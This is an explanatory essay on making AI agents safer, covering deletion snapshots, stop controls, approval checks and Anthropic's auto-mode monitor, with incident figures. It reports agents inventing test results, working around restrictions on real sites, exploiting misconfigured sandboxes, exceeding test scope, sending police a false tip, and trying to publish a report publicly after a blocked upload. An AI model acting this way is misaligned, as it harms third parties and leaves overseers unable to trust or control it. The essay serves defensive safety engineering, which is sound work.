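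*Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before an agent overwrites or deletes anything. This would address a common kind of harm, since 39 percent of the 207 incidents and exploits examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* involved deletion. The snapshots must be stored where the agent can't delete them. They can't undo a sent email or a change to another company's system, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions like these.

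The simulated network resembles Amazon's gamma stage more than a canary, because no real users depend on it. In a true canary, the agent would change one server or 1 percent of the records, then wait while a separate system checked the result. Agents that write code can get this kind of check with almost no extra work. At Adobe and Nuro, for example, agents hand finished code changes to engineers for review, and those changes can then go through the usual staged release. An agent that changes production directly skips all these stages, as Kiro did, according to the Financial Times.

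### Stopping an agent

People usually notice trouble too late to stop it. None of the reports that Yan studied describes a user noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 of the 30 cases the user noticed only after the damage was done. Treynor and colleagues allow an engineer five minutes to start looking at an alert. An agent that runs a command every two seconds will run 150 commands in that time.

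Agents don't reliably report their own mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that, among incidents where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11 percent.

Some stop controls are therefore automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one for the company's tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to leave it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the control blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

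Yan found that stopping an agent often prevented the next step but left the user unsure what state the system was in. A database may be halfway through a conversion, and deletions the agent has already queued on other machines will still run. Besides ending the task, a good stop control would withdraw the agent's credentials and cancel its queued work.

### When an agent tries another route

An AI agent sometimes looks for a way around a barrier, which a bad configuration file doesn't do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

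In one case, the agent apparently didn't need a workaround. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic couldn't roll back the tip by stopping the test, because the police had already received it.

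Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) points out that Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, and affected real people and organisations. The testers had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The rate for ordinary office work is probably much lower.

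The more dangerous actions an agent tries, the more likely it is that one will get past an imperfect check. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what a user authorised, and it missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. If a faulty script keeps sending the same command, the check will probably keep blocking it. But if an agent tries three different dangerous actions, and the check has an independent 17 percent chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43 percent. This is a good reason to stop an agent after a few blocked actions.

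After a block, an agent's next attempt is usually safer, and Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer path. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from its ability to find another route, but a route can serve the user's goal and still be unacceptable. In one case, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it.

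Ordinary software also looks for other routes in a limited way. Microsoft's traffic management did so during the November 2026 outage, but engineers had written its rules and could have listed the possible routes beforehand. An agent can combine any of its tools into a new route, so a list of forbidden actions is likely to have gaps.

Limits on what an agent can reach should work better, because they don't require anyone to predict how the agent will get there. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had reviewed recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the company's sandbox to reach outside systems it shouldn't have. The models did take advantage of various sandboxes that people had misconfigured. According to Amazon, the Kiro outage also began with a configuration mistake.

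After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked reliably. This is about as much decoupling as a company can get, but it limits the evaluations, because some of them used the internet to see how Claude handled real tasks. The new monitoring blocked every case in the report, but it will be harder to show that it can block kinds of behaviour nobody has seen yet.

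### Agents that share tools, memory and models

Agents that rely on the same source can spread a fault without exchanging messages. In the one incident where Amazon acknowledged a role for AI, the bad advice came from an outdated wiki page. An engineer might know the page was old, but every agent that relies on it can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, which makes the page a source of common-mode failure.

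Shared memory can make this worse, because later agents may treat a wrong conclusion saved by one agent as fact. Jarmak explains that when agents work in a sequence, errors spread to all the later work, but they can stay local if the shared system records where each item came from and whether anyone has verified it. These records also let engineers find and remove work that depended on a bad entry.

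Agents that share a tool can overload it with retries, as other programs do, and the same retry limits and jitter apply. They can also overwrite each other's work. Suppose a system gives agent A's job to agent B because A seems to have stopped. If A was only slow, it may later replace B's new changes with its own old ones. To prevent this, the system can number each assignment and the target system can reject changes that carry an old number, a check similar to the one AWS's delayed DNS Enactor needed.

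When one agent delegates a task to another, it can pass on authority that the task doesn't need. For example, an agent that writes tests shouldn't inherit the right to deploy code. The second agent also receives its instructions as though a user had written them, which makes an unauthorised task look legitimate. Auto mode therefore checks the task when an agent delegates it, and checks the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first agent. It can refuse the delegation, but only attaches a warning to suspicious results.

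Using one agent to check another helps less if both run on the same model, since they tend to miss the same problems. Auto mode's checker is a Claude model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent at least can't use them to persuade it to approve a command.

### Whether human approval adds slack

Asking a person before each risky action creates a pause in which somebody could catch a mistake. In practice, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its requests. Most of these are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester got one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode checked the same commands, with these results:

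| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. Using both would have caught 89.6 percent, so the human check would have added almost nothing to auto mode. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, instead of 6. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

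Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers were not working on their own projects. An engineer looking after a live database would probably be more careful than they were. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

When an agent asks for approval seems to matter a lot. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents but only 3 percent of its individual requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are at least reading them. Reading every command would take too long, more than an hour a day for 200 requests at 20 seconds each. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes such review as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

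The approval rule that the Financial Times reported at Amazon would face the same limit. Suppose ten developers each make eight AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes a senior engineer 15 minutes. The reviews would take 20 hours a day, the full working day of two and a half senior engineers. If only one change in 20 is hard to reverse and the engineers review only those, the reviews would take one hour a day. Software would then have to identify those changes by what they can affect, because the agent's description may be wrong.
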